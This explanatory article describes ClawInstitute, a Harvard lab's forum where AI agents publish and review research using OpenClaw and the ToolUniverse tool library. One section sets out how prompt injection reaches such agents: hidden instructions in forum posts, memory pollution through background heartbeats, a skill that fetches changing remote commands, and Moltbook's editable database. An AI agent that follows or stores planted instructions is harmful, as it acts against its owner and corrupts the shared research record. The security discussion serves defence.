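# ClawInstitute, Harvard's online research platform for AI agents

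## What ClawInstitute is and how it began

ClawInstitute is a website where AI agents do research together. They publish research posts, review and comment on each other's posts, and run computer experiments to test their claims. The Zitnik Lab at Harvard opened the site in March 2026. Marinka Zitnik, an associate professor, heads the lab, which works within both Harvard Medical School and the Kempner Institute, Harvard's institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence. Two researchers in the lab, Ada Fang and Shanghua Gao, led the project. Fang is a Kempner graduate fellow and, according to the lab's *Group Members* page, a PhD student. Gao is a research fellow at the medical school.

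An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. It might run code, search a database or call other software. For example, an agent asked to make a protein more stable can look the protein up, write and run a script that scores possible changes, read the scores and try again with better candidates, all without further human input. A plain chatbot would answer the same request with a paragraph of advice.

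An AI scientist is an AI agent set up for research tasks, such as proposing and testing hypotheses. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) used the term in this sense five months before the launch. The term describes an agent's purpose, so it applies even to an agent that does research badly.

### The launch

The Zitnik Lab announced the site on 16 March 2026 in a three-sentence notice, *Claw Institute* (2026). The lab describes it as "a research exchange for AI scientists", a shared space in which agents publish ideas, challenge claims, use scientific tools and build on one another's work. The lab gives no data, but it says that what the agents have done so far suggests a different way of doing research, with "societies of AI scientists" working alongside humans. Five days later, the lab introduced a broader initiative called Open AI Scientists in a single sentence in *Open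 'AI Scientists' Initiative* (2026), without explaining how the two projects relate.

A much fuller account followed on 25 March, when *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) appeared on the Kempner Institute's own website, quoting Fang and Gao at length. Harvard's news site carried a two-minute version. Because the launch coverage comes from the lab and the university that houses it, it is good evidence of what the founders meant to build and how they went about it, but rather weaker evidence of how well the platform works.

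John describes a simple process in which Fang and Gao started some OpenClaw agents, gave them access to ToolUniverse (the lab's open-source library of scientific tools), and designed them to review other agents' research. At least some of the site's first users were therefore the lab's own agents.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that works as a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay, and the project went through several more names before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, relies on an outside language model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. With the user's permission, it manages files, reads emails and controls applications. It can also act without a new prompt each time,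 using a recurring wake-up that its users call a heartbeat. Security researchers dislike how much access this requires, partly because the agent can follow instructions hidden in an email or web page.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with one agent starting a thread on any subject and others replying. Humans are not supposed to join the discussion, but by early February a reporter for *Wired* had written about getting in.

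ClawInstitute took its agents from OpenClaw and its format from Moltbook. Gao told John that the team saw the opportunity after OpenClaw came out, and that they wanted a version "to really solve research problems with real scientific tools". The lab therefore limited the subject to research and gave the agents ways to check what they posted. It announced the platform about seven weeks after Moltbook opened, which is fast for an academic project and was presumably possible only because the main parts already existed.

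OpenClaw was unusually easy to adapt for science because users extend it with "skills", folders of plain-text instructions on how to carry out a task or call a tool. A biologist can get the agent to follow a particular genomics procedure by writing the procedure down, without changing the program. According to *Claw4Science*, a preprint from March 2026, this format made it easier to contribute and led to rapid growth in scientific projects around OpenClaw, but the growth also left those projects fragmented. *pAI/MSc* (2026) similarly reports that people quickly built ecosystems of scientific agents on top of OpenClaw, although it is not a research agent in the narrow sense. ClawInstitute was one of several such efforts, and other groups were opening research forums for agents in the same weeks.

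### Why the founders built it

Fang wanted the platform to be a network of AI scientists that criticise each other's research, as human scientists do. She told John that Einstein often walked home with the logician Kurt Gödel, and that many of her own ideas come from conversations in the lab or at conferences. But "most AI scientists worked alone", she said, or at best as a couple of agents reviewing each other on some task.

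Fang's description slightly oversimplifies the history. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, May 2026), a paper on the lab's later system of agent teams, surveys the earlier work, some of which fits the description better than the rest. AIDE and Autoresearch, two agents that improve a program by repeated trial, each follow a single line of search. But other systems were already dividing the work among specialised roles, as a small research group does, before ClawInstitute existed. The Virtual Lab, which designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19 and appeared in *Nature* in 2025, has a principal investigator, scientists and a critic. STELLA, a biomedical system, has a manager, a developer, a critic and an agent that makes new tools.

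Gao and colleagues criticize how such systems coordinate their work. A planner splits up the problem, a search algorithm ranks the proposals, or the agents discuss until they agree. They argue that all of these methods assume someone can divide the problem into stable directions at the start, whereas in long research the promising directions keep changing. Fang's complaint is stronger when narrowed to coordination. Scientists at a conference choose their own problems and argue with whomever they like, and few of the earlier systems gave agents that kind of freedom. Fang says humans still "set the direction" on the public ClawInstitute, however, so it is not a society that runs itself.

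Gao's second reason is that agents can correct one another's mistakes, which an agent working alone may not notice. Gao told John that an agent on ClawInstitute may judge its own post good while others object, and it then adjusts in response to their feedback. Gao expects each agent to improve its own skills this way over time. Fang adds that agents can keep up the exchange around the clock, while humans have to sleep.

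These reasons rest on an analogy with human science, which the founders know has a weakness. Conversation helps people partly because they know different things and are prepared to disagree. AI models, Fang concedes, can be very homogeneous and tend to be agreeable. The research that Gao and colleagues review also includes cases in which a group of agents did worse than its best single member. As of March 2026, nobody had shown that discussion helps AI agents as it helps scientists, so it seems fairest to take the platform as John presents it, as a way to explore whether it does.

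### The picture of the network

With the article came a picture by Fang of activity on the site. It is a network diagram in which circles stand for agents and diamonds for posts. The lines between them record several different things:

- an agent co-authored or reviewed a post;
- agents commented on each other's posts;
- two posts share a topic, or one cites the other.

An inset enlarges one part of the diagram to show one agent, a red dot in the centre, and its interactions with the agents around it.

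If the diagram plots real activity, as the caption indicates, then agents on the site reviewed and commented on each other's work and wrote together. The caption gives no totals, dates or breakdown by type of link, so it doesn't show how much of each they did. Having many lines is also a poor measure of collaboration, because a topic link could connect two posts about the same protein even if neither author had read the other's work. The number of reviews that led an author to change or withdraw a claim would be a better measure, but no such figure accompanies the picture.

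### Size and present status

Neither the lab's notice nor John's article includes the number of agents or posts. They also don't include any rules on who may join, such as whether an outside laboratory could register its own agent or whether a person had to vouch for it. If the team released these details at launch, they are in the blog post on the project's homepage or in Fang's thread on X. The notice and the article also include no measured results. John reports an early test in which agents proposed mutations to improve a protein, but gives no score and no comparison with a single agent on the same task.

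In the spring of 2026 Alex K. Chen, a commentator outside Harvard, published a post titled *ClawInstitute*, which describes the site as a "public exchange" and rates its quality control and level of detail above those of two other platforms, beach.science and ScienceClaw × Infinite. Chen provides no sample of posts, states no method and plainly admires Zitnik's lab, so the ranking is one reader's impression. A second post, *Links on agent swarms and autonomous/agent-mediated science*, links to a wiki page on the site about "autoresearch", meaning research that agents conduct by themselves. The site evidently held some reference pages as well as discussion.

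Around April 2026, Chen posted a long text written with Claude's help on another forum, explaining that the ClawInstitute login was not working. This passing remark is limited evidence, but it suggests that someone outside the lab had an account, or at least expected to get one, and that a human could hope to post AI-assisted writing there.

In May, the journal *Nature Methods* featured the lab's work on AI agents for science, including ClawInstitute. The Zitnik Lab (2026) announced the feature and described the platform as "shared research boards" where agents develop ideas together over time, a more modest phrase than the "societies of AI scientists" of two months earlier. The lab's news list continues to November 2026 but doesn't mention ClawInstitute after May. Later entries about AI scientists cover other work, such as the acceptance of *AutoScientists* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning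 conference, and a NeurIPS workshop on verification.

The lack of any mention on a news page is weak evidence of decline, since laboratories seldom announce that a website is still running. But no figures for the site's use in late 2026 have come to light, nor has any notice of its closure.

Gao has released a software package, also called clawinstitute, that lets anyone run a private server on their own machine. The Pkg Stats *clawinstitute* page lists it at version 0.1.3 and describes it as a way to run AutoScientists locally. The package keeps its own database on the user's computer, so a new release doesn't show that agents are still posting on the public site.

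## How agents post, review and keep running

A language model runs only when it receives a request, and it keeps no record of the exchange. An agent on ClawInstitute has to return to the site day after day, keep track of what it posted and identify who disagreed. OpenClaw makes this possible with a timer that starts the agent at regular intervals and a folder of text files that holds the information the agent needs when it starts.

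### One heartbeat

Gao told John that the timer, called the heartbeat, "will keep the agent working for 24 hours" without human supervision. The agent works in short sessions. The default interval between them was 30 minutes, or 48 sessions a day, according to *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, a manual page from January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. Owners could choose another interval or turn the heartbeat off. The launch coverage of ClawInstitute doesn't give the interval its agents used, and the times when agents post may not match a stated interval anyway. Moltbook's heartbeat has agents visit about every four hours, but *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts.

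The wake-up is a message to the model. In the January version, OpenClaw sent a fixed prompt telling the agent to read a checklist file named HEARTBEAT.md, if there was one, and to consider its outstanding tasks. The owner puts routine jobs on the checklist, such as looking for new papers every 24 hours, an example given in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026). A ClawInstitute agent's list would presumably include reading new posts and answering reviews of its own posts. Humans can give much of their direction through the checklist, and the agents seem to need it. Fang told John that unprompted agents "don't know what to do" and produce nothing useful if left to converse.

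OpenClaw then puts together the model's context, which is all the text the model is given to produce a reply. This includes the agent's instructions and some of its saved notes. The agent starts using the site only after this step.

On a busy forum an agent can't read everything, because every post takes up room in the context and costs money to process. Gao and colleagues describe how the AutoScientists software deals with this. The agent first fetches a list of shared items with the author, time and version of each, then opens only the ones it considers relevant. An agent that picks badly will miss relevant items, possibly including a post that already refuted its idea.

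Next the agent decides whether to post, review, comment or do nothing. The language model makes this decision the way it writes a sentence, by continuing the text in its context, so the wording of the instructions matters a lot. Doing nothing is an acceptable choice. In the January version, an agent with nothing to report replied with a short code, which OpenClaw removed to avoid bothering the owner. The default instructions that OpenClaw supplied around July 2026 included a rule that agents stay quiet when nothing was new since the last check. OpenClaw's developers wrote that rule for personal assistants, but a research forum needs something like it even more. If a hundred agents each left one comment at every half-hourly wake-up, they would produce 4,800 comments a day, few of which could add anything new.

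If the agent has something to say, it can check its claims first, for example by fetching a dataset, running a script or calling one of the scientific tools in ToolUniverse. It then reads the output, writes its post or review, saves its notes and stops.

In AutoScientists, each wake-up is a separate session that closes after one heartbeat. The loop that starts the next session passes on only the agent's identity, and the agent recovers its role and the state of the work from saved records. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the ordinary OpenClaw heartbeat of spring 2026 was instead a scheduled turn in the agent's main session, the same running conversation in which the owner gives it instructions. This difference matters for security because whatever an OpenClaw agent read on a forum could end up beside its owner's messages.

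According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, heartbeats have since become ordinary scheduled jobs, which the program calls automations. The default check still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, but owners can have a job start with a fresh context each time. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running, and its upgrade tool copies the file's old checklist into the new job.

### The files that carry an agent from one session to the next

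"The model only remembers what gets saved to disk," as OpenClaw's *Memory overview* puts it. The files are plain text, so a person can open them in any editor and see what the agent will read next time. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University, which runs several of these agents, gives a plain description of most of them in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Details have changed between versions, but the main files are these:

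| File | What it holds | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, values and manner of writing | At the start of a session |
| AGENTS.md | Working rules, such as when to speak and what needs permission | At the start of a session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and lessons | At the start of a private session with the owner |
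| Daily notes | What happened on a given day | Today's and yesterday's, when a new session starts |
| SKILL.md, one per skill | How to do one kind of task | When the task comes up |
| HEARTBEAT.md | The routine checklist | At each heartbeat, until automations replaced it |

SOUL.md is the closest thing an agent has to a character. Two agents that use the same model can behave differently if one's file describes a blunt sceptic and the other's describes a patient explainer. The files are separate from the model, so in principle an owner could switch an agent to another model and keep its notes. Some of the Bau Lab's agents use Claude and others use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, with the same kinds of file. It is less clear how far a character file can make agents think differently from one another. Fang worries that AI models are too alike, and a paragraph of instructions doesn't give an agent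 knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

An agent's memory has two layers. The agent writes rough notes in the day's file as it works, and the important parts later go into MEMORY.md. Agents used to sort the notes themselves every few days, but OpenClaw now has a background process called "dreaming" that scores the notes and promotes the ones that pass. When MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but shortens the copy it puts in the context, so the agent may not see every lesson it has saved.

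The arrangement suits research better than it may sound, since a scientist's notebook is also useful only when someone rereads it. But scientists partly remember the work they recorded, while an agent starts a new session with only its notes. If it wrote "tested the hypothesis, no effect" without naming the dataset, it can't recall the dataset in a later session, although it may be able to find it in an old post or a saved transcript.

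### Posts, comments and workspaces

The private ClawInstitute server that comes with AutoScientists has six main kinds of object: workshops, workspaces, posts, comments, tags and notifications. The public site may differ. Fang's picture of the public network shows that it had posts, comments, reviews and co-authors, but the rest of this description applies to the local software.

A post is the basic unit. An agent uses it to set out an idea, plan or result, and other agents reply in comments. AutoScientists agents, for instance, use posts to propose experiments and announce results, with a label to distinguish the two. Workshops are for discussion, and workspaces are for shared files. Tags sort posts, and notifications alert an agent to things that concern it, such as replies. Notifications are more useful to an agent than to a person, because an agent in a fresh session won't remember that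 it was waiting for an answer.

This list has no separate object for reviews, so a review on the local server is presumably a comment that judges the post. But Fang's picture shows reviewing a post and commenting on one as different links, so the public site may have had a separate form for reviews, or Fang may have sorted the comments afterwards.

Two agents may try to change the same shared file at once, a problem that discussion forums mostly avoid. Gao and colleagues handle this with version numbers in the shared list of planned experiments. Suppose two agents open version 7. The first saves its change and creates version 8. When the second tries to save, the server rejects the change because it is based on version 7, and the agent has to read version 8 and try again. Without this check, the second agent would silently erase the first agent's entry.

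*Links and short posts on agent swarms and autonomous/agent-mediated science* gives an address for the public site's "autoresearch" page with a "w" before the subject. This may be a small clue to how the site divides its material, since the "w" could stand for either "workshop" or "wiki".

### How an agent learns from a bad review

Gao claims that criticism on the platform makes the agents better, so that "each agent has its own optimized skill and keeps evolving". "Skill" here probably has its OpenClaw meaning, a folder of written instructions. If so, an agent that receives a good objection to a post corrects the post and also rewrites its instructions to avoid repeating the mistake.

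OpenClaw encourages the second step. The current default rules in its *AGENTS.md template* tell an agent that has learned a lesson to update its working rules or the relevant skill, and warn that "mental notes do not survive a restart". The Bau Lab has seen its agents do this with practical problems. When software that their browser needed disappeared after a restart, the agents found what was missing, installed it and wrote a startup script to stop the fault recurring.

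All of this changes only the text that the model reads before it answers, not the model itself. A model's knowledge and abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training, and a ClawInstitute agent using Claude or GPT cannot alter them.

Learning of this kind takes effect at the next session and needs no training run. A person can also read the new rule and delete it if it isn't sensible. But this learning is weaker than the word "evolving" suggests. The rule helps only if OpenClaw loads the file and the model follows it, and the Bau Lab notes from experience that understanding a principle "doesn't guarantee following it". Other agents don't benefit unless they read the rule and copy it. Rules can also pile up or contradict each other. An agent can quickly check whether a browser starts, but when it revises a scientific method after a review, it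 often has no such quick test of whether the reviewer was right. Gao gave John no measurements of agents' work before and after they revised their skills, so the claim describes how the system should work, and how much the agents improve is still an open question.

In an invented example, Agent A studies why some cancer cell lines respond to a drug and others don't. At its 9:00 heartbeat, it takes data on 400 cell lines and 18,000 genes, picks the 20 genes whose activity best tracks the response, and builds a formula from them. The formula's predictions correlate with the true responses at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Agent A posts the formula as a promising predictor, saves a note and stops.

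Agent B wakes at 9:20, finds the post and reads the attached script. It objects that Agent A chose the genes using all 400 cell lines and then tested the formula on the same 400. With 18,000 genes to choose from, some will match the responses by chance, and a test on the same data can't reveal this. Agent B asks for a test on cell lines that weren't used to choose the genes.

At 9:30 Agent A wakes, sees the review and reruns the analysis, choosing the genes and fitting the formula on 300 cell lines, then testing on the other 100. The correlation falls to 0.21. Agent A revises the post to say that the evidence for the formula is weak, thanks Agent B and adds a line to its skill file for this kind of analysis: "Set aside the test data before choosing genes." The model retains nothing from Agent B's review, but when Agent A starts work on a different drug two weeks later, it splits the data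 first because the line is in the skill file.

The example is favourable because Agent B was right and could point to the fault in the script. If Agent B had been wrong but persuasive, Agent A could have written down a bad rule in the same way and followed it for months.

### When strangers write what an agent reads

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's forum post as text in its context. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training is imperfect, so an agent may follow an order disguised as part of a discussion. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and OpenClaw agents' access to their owners' computers makes it more dangerous.

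Such posts appeared on Moltbook almost at once. Weidener and colleagues report that one early study collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first three days and identified 506 prompt injection attacks, or about one for every 45 items. These were attempts, and most may have failed. Still, an agent that reads a few dozen posts at each heartbeat would have come across them regularly.

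The heartbeat and the memory files make the danger last longer. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines what happens when an agent reads misleading material on a social site during a background check. In the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, that material could enter the session the agent shared with its owner, and the agent might later save it to long-term memory. The owner didn't have to click on anything and might never learn of it, because OpenClaw could hide heartbeat messages. A later update addressed the retention of these background turns in the main record, but the paper argues that the underlying risk remained because the agent could still process background reading and its owner's requests in the same context.

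OpenClaw has since added a more direct defence. It records where memory files came from, leaves files recorded as untrusted out of the automatic context, and stops untrusted notes from being promoted to long-term memory. OpenClaw also reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had supplied a security tool to harden the platform and that Tencent had added full-time maintainers who work partly on security.

This defence, however, is hard to reconcile with ClawInstitute's central idea, which is that agents should improve by writing other agents' criticism into their lasting instructions. An attacker who wants to corrupt an agent's memory relies on the same behaviour. A strict rule against saving anything that came from strangers would block the attacks, but also a good part of the learning. A looser rule would need something to separate genuine lessons from planted ones, and the obvious candidate is the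 same language model that the planted text is designed to fool. Having a human approve each change to a skill would be safer but slower, and the platform would lose some of the round-the-clock operation that attracted the founders to the heartbeat.

Aclawdemy, another site where agents do research together, goes further and offers a skill that tells an agent to fetch a file of instructions from the site every four hours and follow it. An automated security audit of May 2026, published in ClawHub's *Aclawdemy* (2026), passed the skill and found no sign of malicious intent, but called the arrangement a high-risk capability because the skill's owner can give every subscribed agent new commands at any time. The arrangement lets the site improve its procedures without asking agents' owners to reinstall anything. But those owners have then approved a web address whose contents can change later,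 and anyone who broke into the site could command the agents too.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook had such a weakness. On 31 January 2026, three days after the site opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access its main database, as they describe in *Hacking Moltbook*. The database held the login credentials of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. An outsider could have used the credentials to post as any agent on the site. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts.

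Wiz contacted Moltbook that evening, and Moltbook fixed the holes in four steps over just over three hours. The first repairs protected the private data but left the posts editable, which Wiz found only when it tested again. Wiz traced the original fault to a single missing setting. Moltbook's founder, Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so others may also have found it before the repair.

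Wiz considers the ability to alter posts more serious than the leak. A person would probably ignore a vandalised post, but an agent may act on it, and thousands of agents might read it within a few hours. Because the database was open, nobody can be sure who wrote what on Moltbook in its first days. That is embarrassing for a social network, but on a research site it would undermine the record of who claimed what, and when.

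Even after the repairs, one person could still register many agents on Moltbook, at least at the time of the review. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The platform also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI "or just a human with a script", as Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). This matters for peer review among agents, because ten favourable reviews look like broad agreement but amount to a single opinion if one person runs all ten agents. Votes didn't help either, since they pushed cryptocurrency promotions and hostile manifestos up Moltbook's rankings, according to Weidener and colleagues. The site still kept growing, and on 3 March, about two weeks before ClawInstitute opened, Wieczorek recorded 2.85 million agents and 12.1 million comments.

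### ClawInstitute's own safeguards

The lab's launch notice and John's article don't mention any security measures for ClawInstitute, such as checking agents' identities, screening posts for hidden instructions, or limiting what an agent can access on the computer where it runs. Fang and Gao may well have dealt with all of this, since Moltbook's problems were public by the time they launched. Limiting the site to research probably keeps out some cryptocurrency promotion, but it offers little protection against instructions hidden in research posts.

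More is known about the local software. Each AutoScientists agent has its own credential, and the version check prevents accidental overwriting of the experiment list. In the published experiments a single research group started all the agents, so no outsiders posted on the forum. Gao and colleagues say that use beyond such tests would require safeguards they did not evaluate. These include the two that an open site would need most, human approval for sensitive actions and sandboxed code execution, which means running an agent's programs in a sealed-off area where they can't damage anything else.

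Weidener and colleagues are building ClawdLab, another research platform for agents, and plan to have a prompt injection filter working before they admit outside agents. ClawInstitute's exposure to prompt injection also depends on who can join. If only the lab's own agents can post, an attacker has no easy way onto the forum. Even then, the agents read scientific papers and query outside databases, where strangers could plant malicious instructions.

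## The scientific tools and the protein-mutation test

ToolUniverse, the lab's tool library, lets a ClawInstitute agent look up a protein's sequence, fetch a predicted structure and score possible mutations, all with the same form of request. Without it, the agent would have to rely on what its language model learned in training, or find and install the right software itself.

The library grew from more than 600 tools in October 2025, according to Gao and colleagues, to more than 1,000 when ClawInstitute opened, according to John. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it most fully in *ToolUniverse*, a paper they have since revised to cover the 2,777 tools available on 7 July 2026. The agents in the launch test therefore had fewer tools than the revised paper covers, though they probably called them in much the same way.

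In July 2026, about 87% of the library's tools (2,421) looked things up in databases and other collections of data. Another 89 ran machine-learning models, for example to predict whether a chemical is toxic. Seven dealt with feedback and safety, including one that forwarded an agent's question to a human expert and returned the answer. Gao and colleagues designed the system so that a tool could also operate a laboratory instrument, but they list only four automation tools, and the three they name connect agents to AI models on other servers.

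### From a question to a result

Every tool's description gives its name, what it does, its inputs and the form of its output. For each input, the description gives a name, a type (such as text or a whole number), an explanation and whether the agent must supply it. For example, one tool searches ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, for molecules similar to a given one. The agent only has to supply the starting molecule, but it may also set the minimum similarity (80 out of 100 by default) and how many matches to return (20 by default).

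The agent reads this description in its context. It doesn't need to know whether the tool is a small program on the same computer or a large model on a remote server, because ToolUniverse handles the connection.

However, thousands of tool descriptions would take up too much of the agent's context. In the compact mode listed in the Zitnik Lab's *Tutorial Navigation*, the agent sees only four core tools and uses them to reach the others. To find a tool, it describes the ability it needs in ordinary words. The search returns ten tools by default, according to the Zitnik Lab's *Finder Tools*.

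The agent can search by keyword, by meaning, or by having a language model read the descriptions. Keyword search removes common words from the request and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "structures" matches "structure". It then scores each matching word:

Relevance = TF × IDF × log(1 + query frequency)

TF is how often the word appears in a tool's description, IDF is higher for words that are rarer across all descriptions, and query frequency is how often the word appears in the request. The library has so many protein tools that "protein" adds far less to a tool's score than "AlphaFold" does. A match in the tool's name adds a bonus.

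Embedding search, which searches by meaning, can find a tool whose description shares no words with the request. It uses a model to turn the request and each description into long lists of numbers, then picks the descriptions whose lists are closest to the request's. Gao and colleagues trained the model to give related texts similar lists. A language model can also read the descriptions and suggest a sequence of tools for a job with several steps, but the Zitnik Lab's *Tool Finder Tutorial* rates this method as the slowest and most resource-intensive.

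Gao and colleagues trace a simple request through the system: "get me the canonical TP53 protein sequence". TP53 is the gene for p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer, and the canonical sequence is the standard version. An agent could deal with the request in four steps:

1. It searches for a tool that retrieves protein sequences and gets a short list.
2. It reads the descriptions and chooses a tool that fetches sequences from Ensembl, a public genome database.
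3. It writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs, in this case Ensembl's identifier for the protein, ENSP00000269305. A part of ToolUniverse called the Tool Caller checks that the inputs have the right form, then runs the tool.
4. It reads the result, a string of 393 letters beginning MEEPQSDPSV. Each letter stands for one amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins.

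The tool, identifier and result come from a live run, while the search in step 1 is an illustration.

If a check fails, the Tool Caller returns an error message that describes the problem, and the agent can correct the call. Such errors are probably common, because software changes. In an older copy of the Zitnik Lab's *Getting Started with ToolUniverse*, an example search for "protein structure" uses an input named "query", but the finder tools now require one named "description". An agent that followed the old example should get an error and try again.

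ToolUniverse also has more than 130 research skills, which are written workflows that chain several tools together. In one example, a user supplies data on airway cells from four donors, with and without a steroid drug, and asks which genes the drug affects. The skill analyses 63,677 genes and finds 4,028 whose activity differs, including CRISPLD2, the gene that the scientists who collected the data had followed up. This is a good check on the tools, though the result was already known and the data were public.

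Access to the tools makes agents more accurate, at least on questions with known answers. Gao and colleagues tested two agents with and without ToolUniverse on 60 questions that require biomedical databases. A Claude Code agent using Claude Opus 4.8 answered 56.7% correctly without the tools and 78.3% with them. A Codex agent using GPT-5.5 improved from 81.1% to 92.8%, averaged over three runs. On 70 questions about DNA and protein sequences, both agents scored above 90% without the tools and gained about five percentage points with them.

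The Codex comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the tools, because the agent that had them was also told to use them. Still, it makes sense that the tools helped most when the answers were in databases. Finding a better version of a protein is a different kind of task, because the answer shouldn't already be in a database.

### Where tool use goes wrong

The Tool Caller checks the form of a call, so it can't catch an agent that makes a well-formed call to the wrong tool. In July 2026, ToolUniverse had 189 tools for the structures of proteins and other large molecules. Some retrieve experimentally determined structures, and others predict structures. A search for "protein structure" could easily return both. An agent that needs an experimental structure but picks a predictor will get a valid result and no error message.

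An agent can also choose the right tool but misread its output. Biologists write A45G for a mutation that changes the amino acid at position 45 from alanine (A) to glycine (G). But position 1 isn't the same amino acid in every dataset. If a laboratory studied a fragment that began at the protein's 20th amino acid and called that position 1, position 45 in its data would be position 64 in the full protein. An agent that missed the shift would change the wrong amino acid, with no sign of the error in the output.

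The Zitnik Lab's *Mavedb Tools* calls this kind of shift the "#1 silent bug" in analysing such data. The page documents tools for MaveDB, a public database of experiments that measure the effects of mutations. One tool can check the numbering against a reference sequence, but only if the agent supplies the sequence's identifier, which is optional.

Agents can misread statistics in similar ways. In a case study by Gao and colleagues, an agent analysed a trial of the BCG vaccine in health workers and found that vaccination was associated with more severe adverse events, with an odds ratio of 1.53. Reversing the comparison turns the same result into 0.65, so an agent that lost track of which group came first would conclude that the vaccine made the events milder.

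In protein work, the most serious mistake may be to treat a prediction as a measurement, because an agent that does so might design a drug to fit a shape the protein doesn't have. Another case study concerns BLM, a DNA-repair protein of 1,417 amino acids. The agent retrieved a structure from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. The prediction's average confidence was only 60.5 out of 100, because reliable regions alternate with unreliable links. The agent then looked for experimental structures, found detailed ones of the protein's working core, and recommended those for drug design.

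The same agent used a model to predict the safety of a chemical that blocks BLM. The model scored the chemical 0.99 for liver injury, where 1 is the highest risk, and scored five similar chemicals between 0.987 and 0.992. All six scores came from one model and could contain the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Gao and colleagues sensibly treat the pattern as a hypothesis that needs laboratory data.

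Agreement between different models is stronger evidence, although the models may have learned from the same data. ToolUniverse has an interface for running several models on the same mutation to see where they disagree.

Agents can also lose track of the fact that a number is a prediction as they repeat it on the forum. One agent might post that a mutation "has a predicted stability score of 0.93", and a second might repeat that it "makes the protein more stable". By the third post, the name of the model and the word "predicted" could both be missing. ToolUniverse can log every call, which would show where the number came from, but logging is optional and someone would have to check the log.

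In October 2026 the Zitnik Lab introduced BioMirage, a set of four tests for biological reasoning models, which combine a language model with models of DNA, RNA or proteins. The lab found that these models often don't use their biological inputs, so one of them could make a confident prediction about a protein without really using its sequence.

Gao and colleagues have human experts review every tool before it joins the library. But for a tool that connects to an official database, the reviewers check only that ToolUniverse returns the same records as the source, not the records themselves. In their words, ToolUniverse "orchestrates rather than certifies", so a scientist still has to judge the conclusions.

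### The test at launch

In lab-in-the-loop research, a model proposes experiments, people or machines carry them out, and the model uses the results to choose the next experiments. The method suits proteins because they have too many possible combinations of mutations for any laboratory to test them all. A protein of 200 amino acids has 3,800 possible single mutations, since each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids, and about 7.2 million possible pairs of mutations.

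Fang and colleagues used ClawInstitute to simulate this cycle by revealing the results of earlier laboratory experiments on a protein to the agents over several rounds. In each round, the agents used ToolUniverse to reason about the results so far and proposed further mutations that might make the protein work better. Fang told John that the agents searched protein data banks and proposed good mutations "in a very collaborative and scalable manner".

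When the agents proposed a mutation, they received a measurement from earlier laboratory work, and nobody made a new protein for the test. John's summary says that the agents found ways to improve a protein's activity "in a simulated lab environment", which means they picked out mutations that earlier experiments had shown to increase it.

Replaying old data is a reasonable way to start. It is cheap and fast, any number of methods can be tested on the same problem, and the researchers can see how close each one came to the best mutation in the data. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* that most earlier studies optimised a stand-in for the real measurement, used large amounts of data, or both. This left it unclear how the methods would perform in a real project, where a laboratory may be able to measure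 only a few hundred proteins. The ClawInstitute test avoided the first problem by using real measurements, but whether it avoided the second depends on how many results the researchers revealed to the agents.

A replay is limited, though, because the agents can get results only for mutations that the laboratory measured. If they have an unusual idea that isn't in the data, they can't find out whether it works. The replay also leaves out the delays and failed experiments of a live project.

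Besides the scores, John leaves out the protein's name and the number of rounds, though the project's blog post may include them. The Zitnik Lab's launch notice doesn't mention the test.

### Two rounds with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory has measured all 3,800 single mutations of an enzyme with 200 amino acids. The original enzyme has an activity of 1.00, and higher is better. A group of agents can see the enzyme's sequence but not the measurements, and may choose five mutations per round. Every number in this example is invented.

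| Round | Mutation | Why the agents chose it | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S70T | Close to the active site, where the reaction takes place | 0.35 |
| 1 | D112E | Close to the active site | 0.60 |
| 1 | G140A | Predicted to make the enzyme more stable | 0.85 |
| 1 | K31R | Common in related enzymes | 1.05 |
| 1 | L88I | Common in related enzymes | 1.20 |
| 2 | L88V | Another change at position 88 | 1.42 |
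| 2 | L88M | Another change at position 88 | 0.90 |
| 2 | I91V | Close to position 88 | 1.25 |
| 2 | V92I | Close to position 88 | 0.97 |
| 2 | K31Q | Another change at position 31 | 1.01 |

After round 1, one agent posts a plan to avoid the active site and try only mutations at or near position 88. Another objects that a single good result is weak evidence for a whole region, so the group keeps one mutation at position 31. In round 2, the best activity rises from 1.20 to 1.42.

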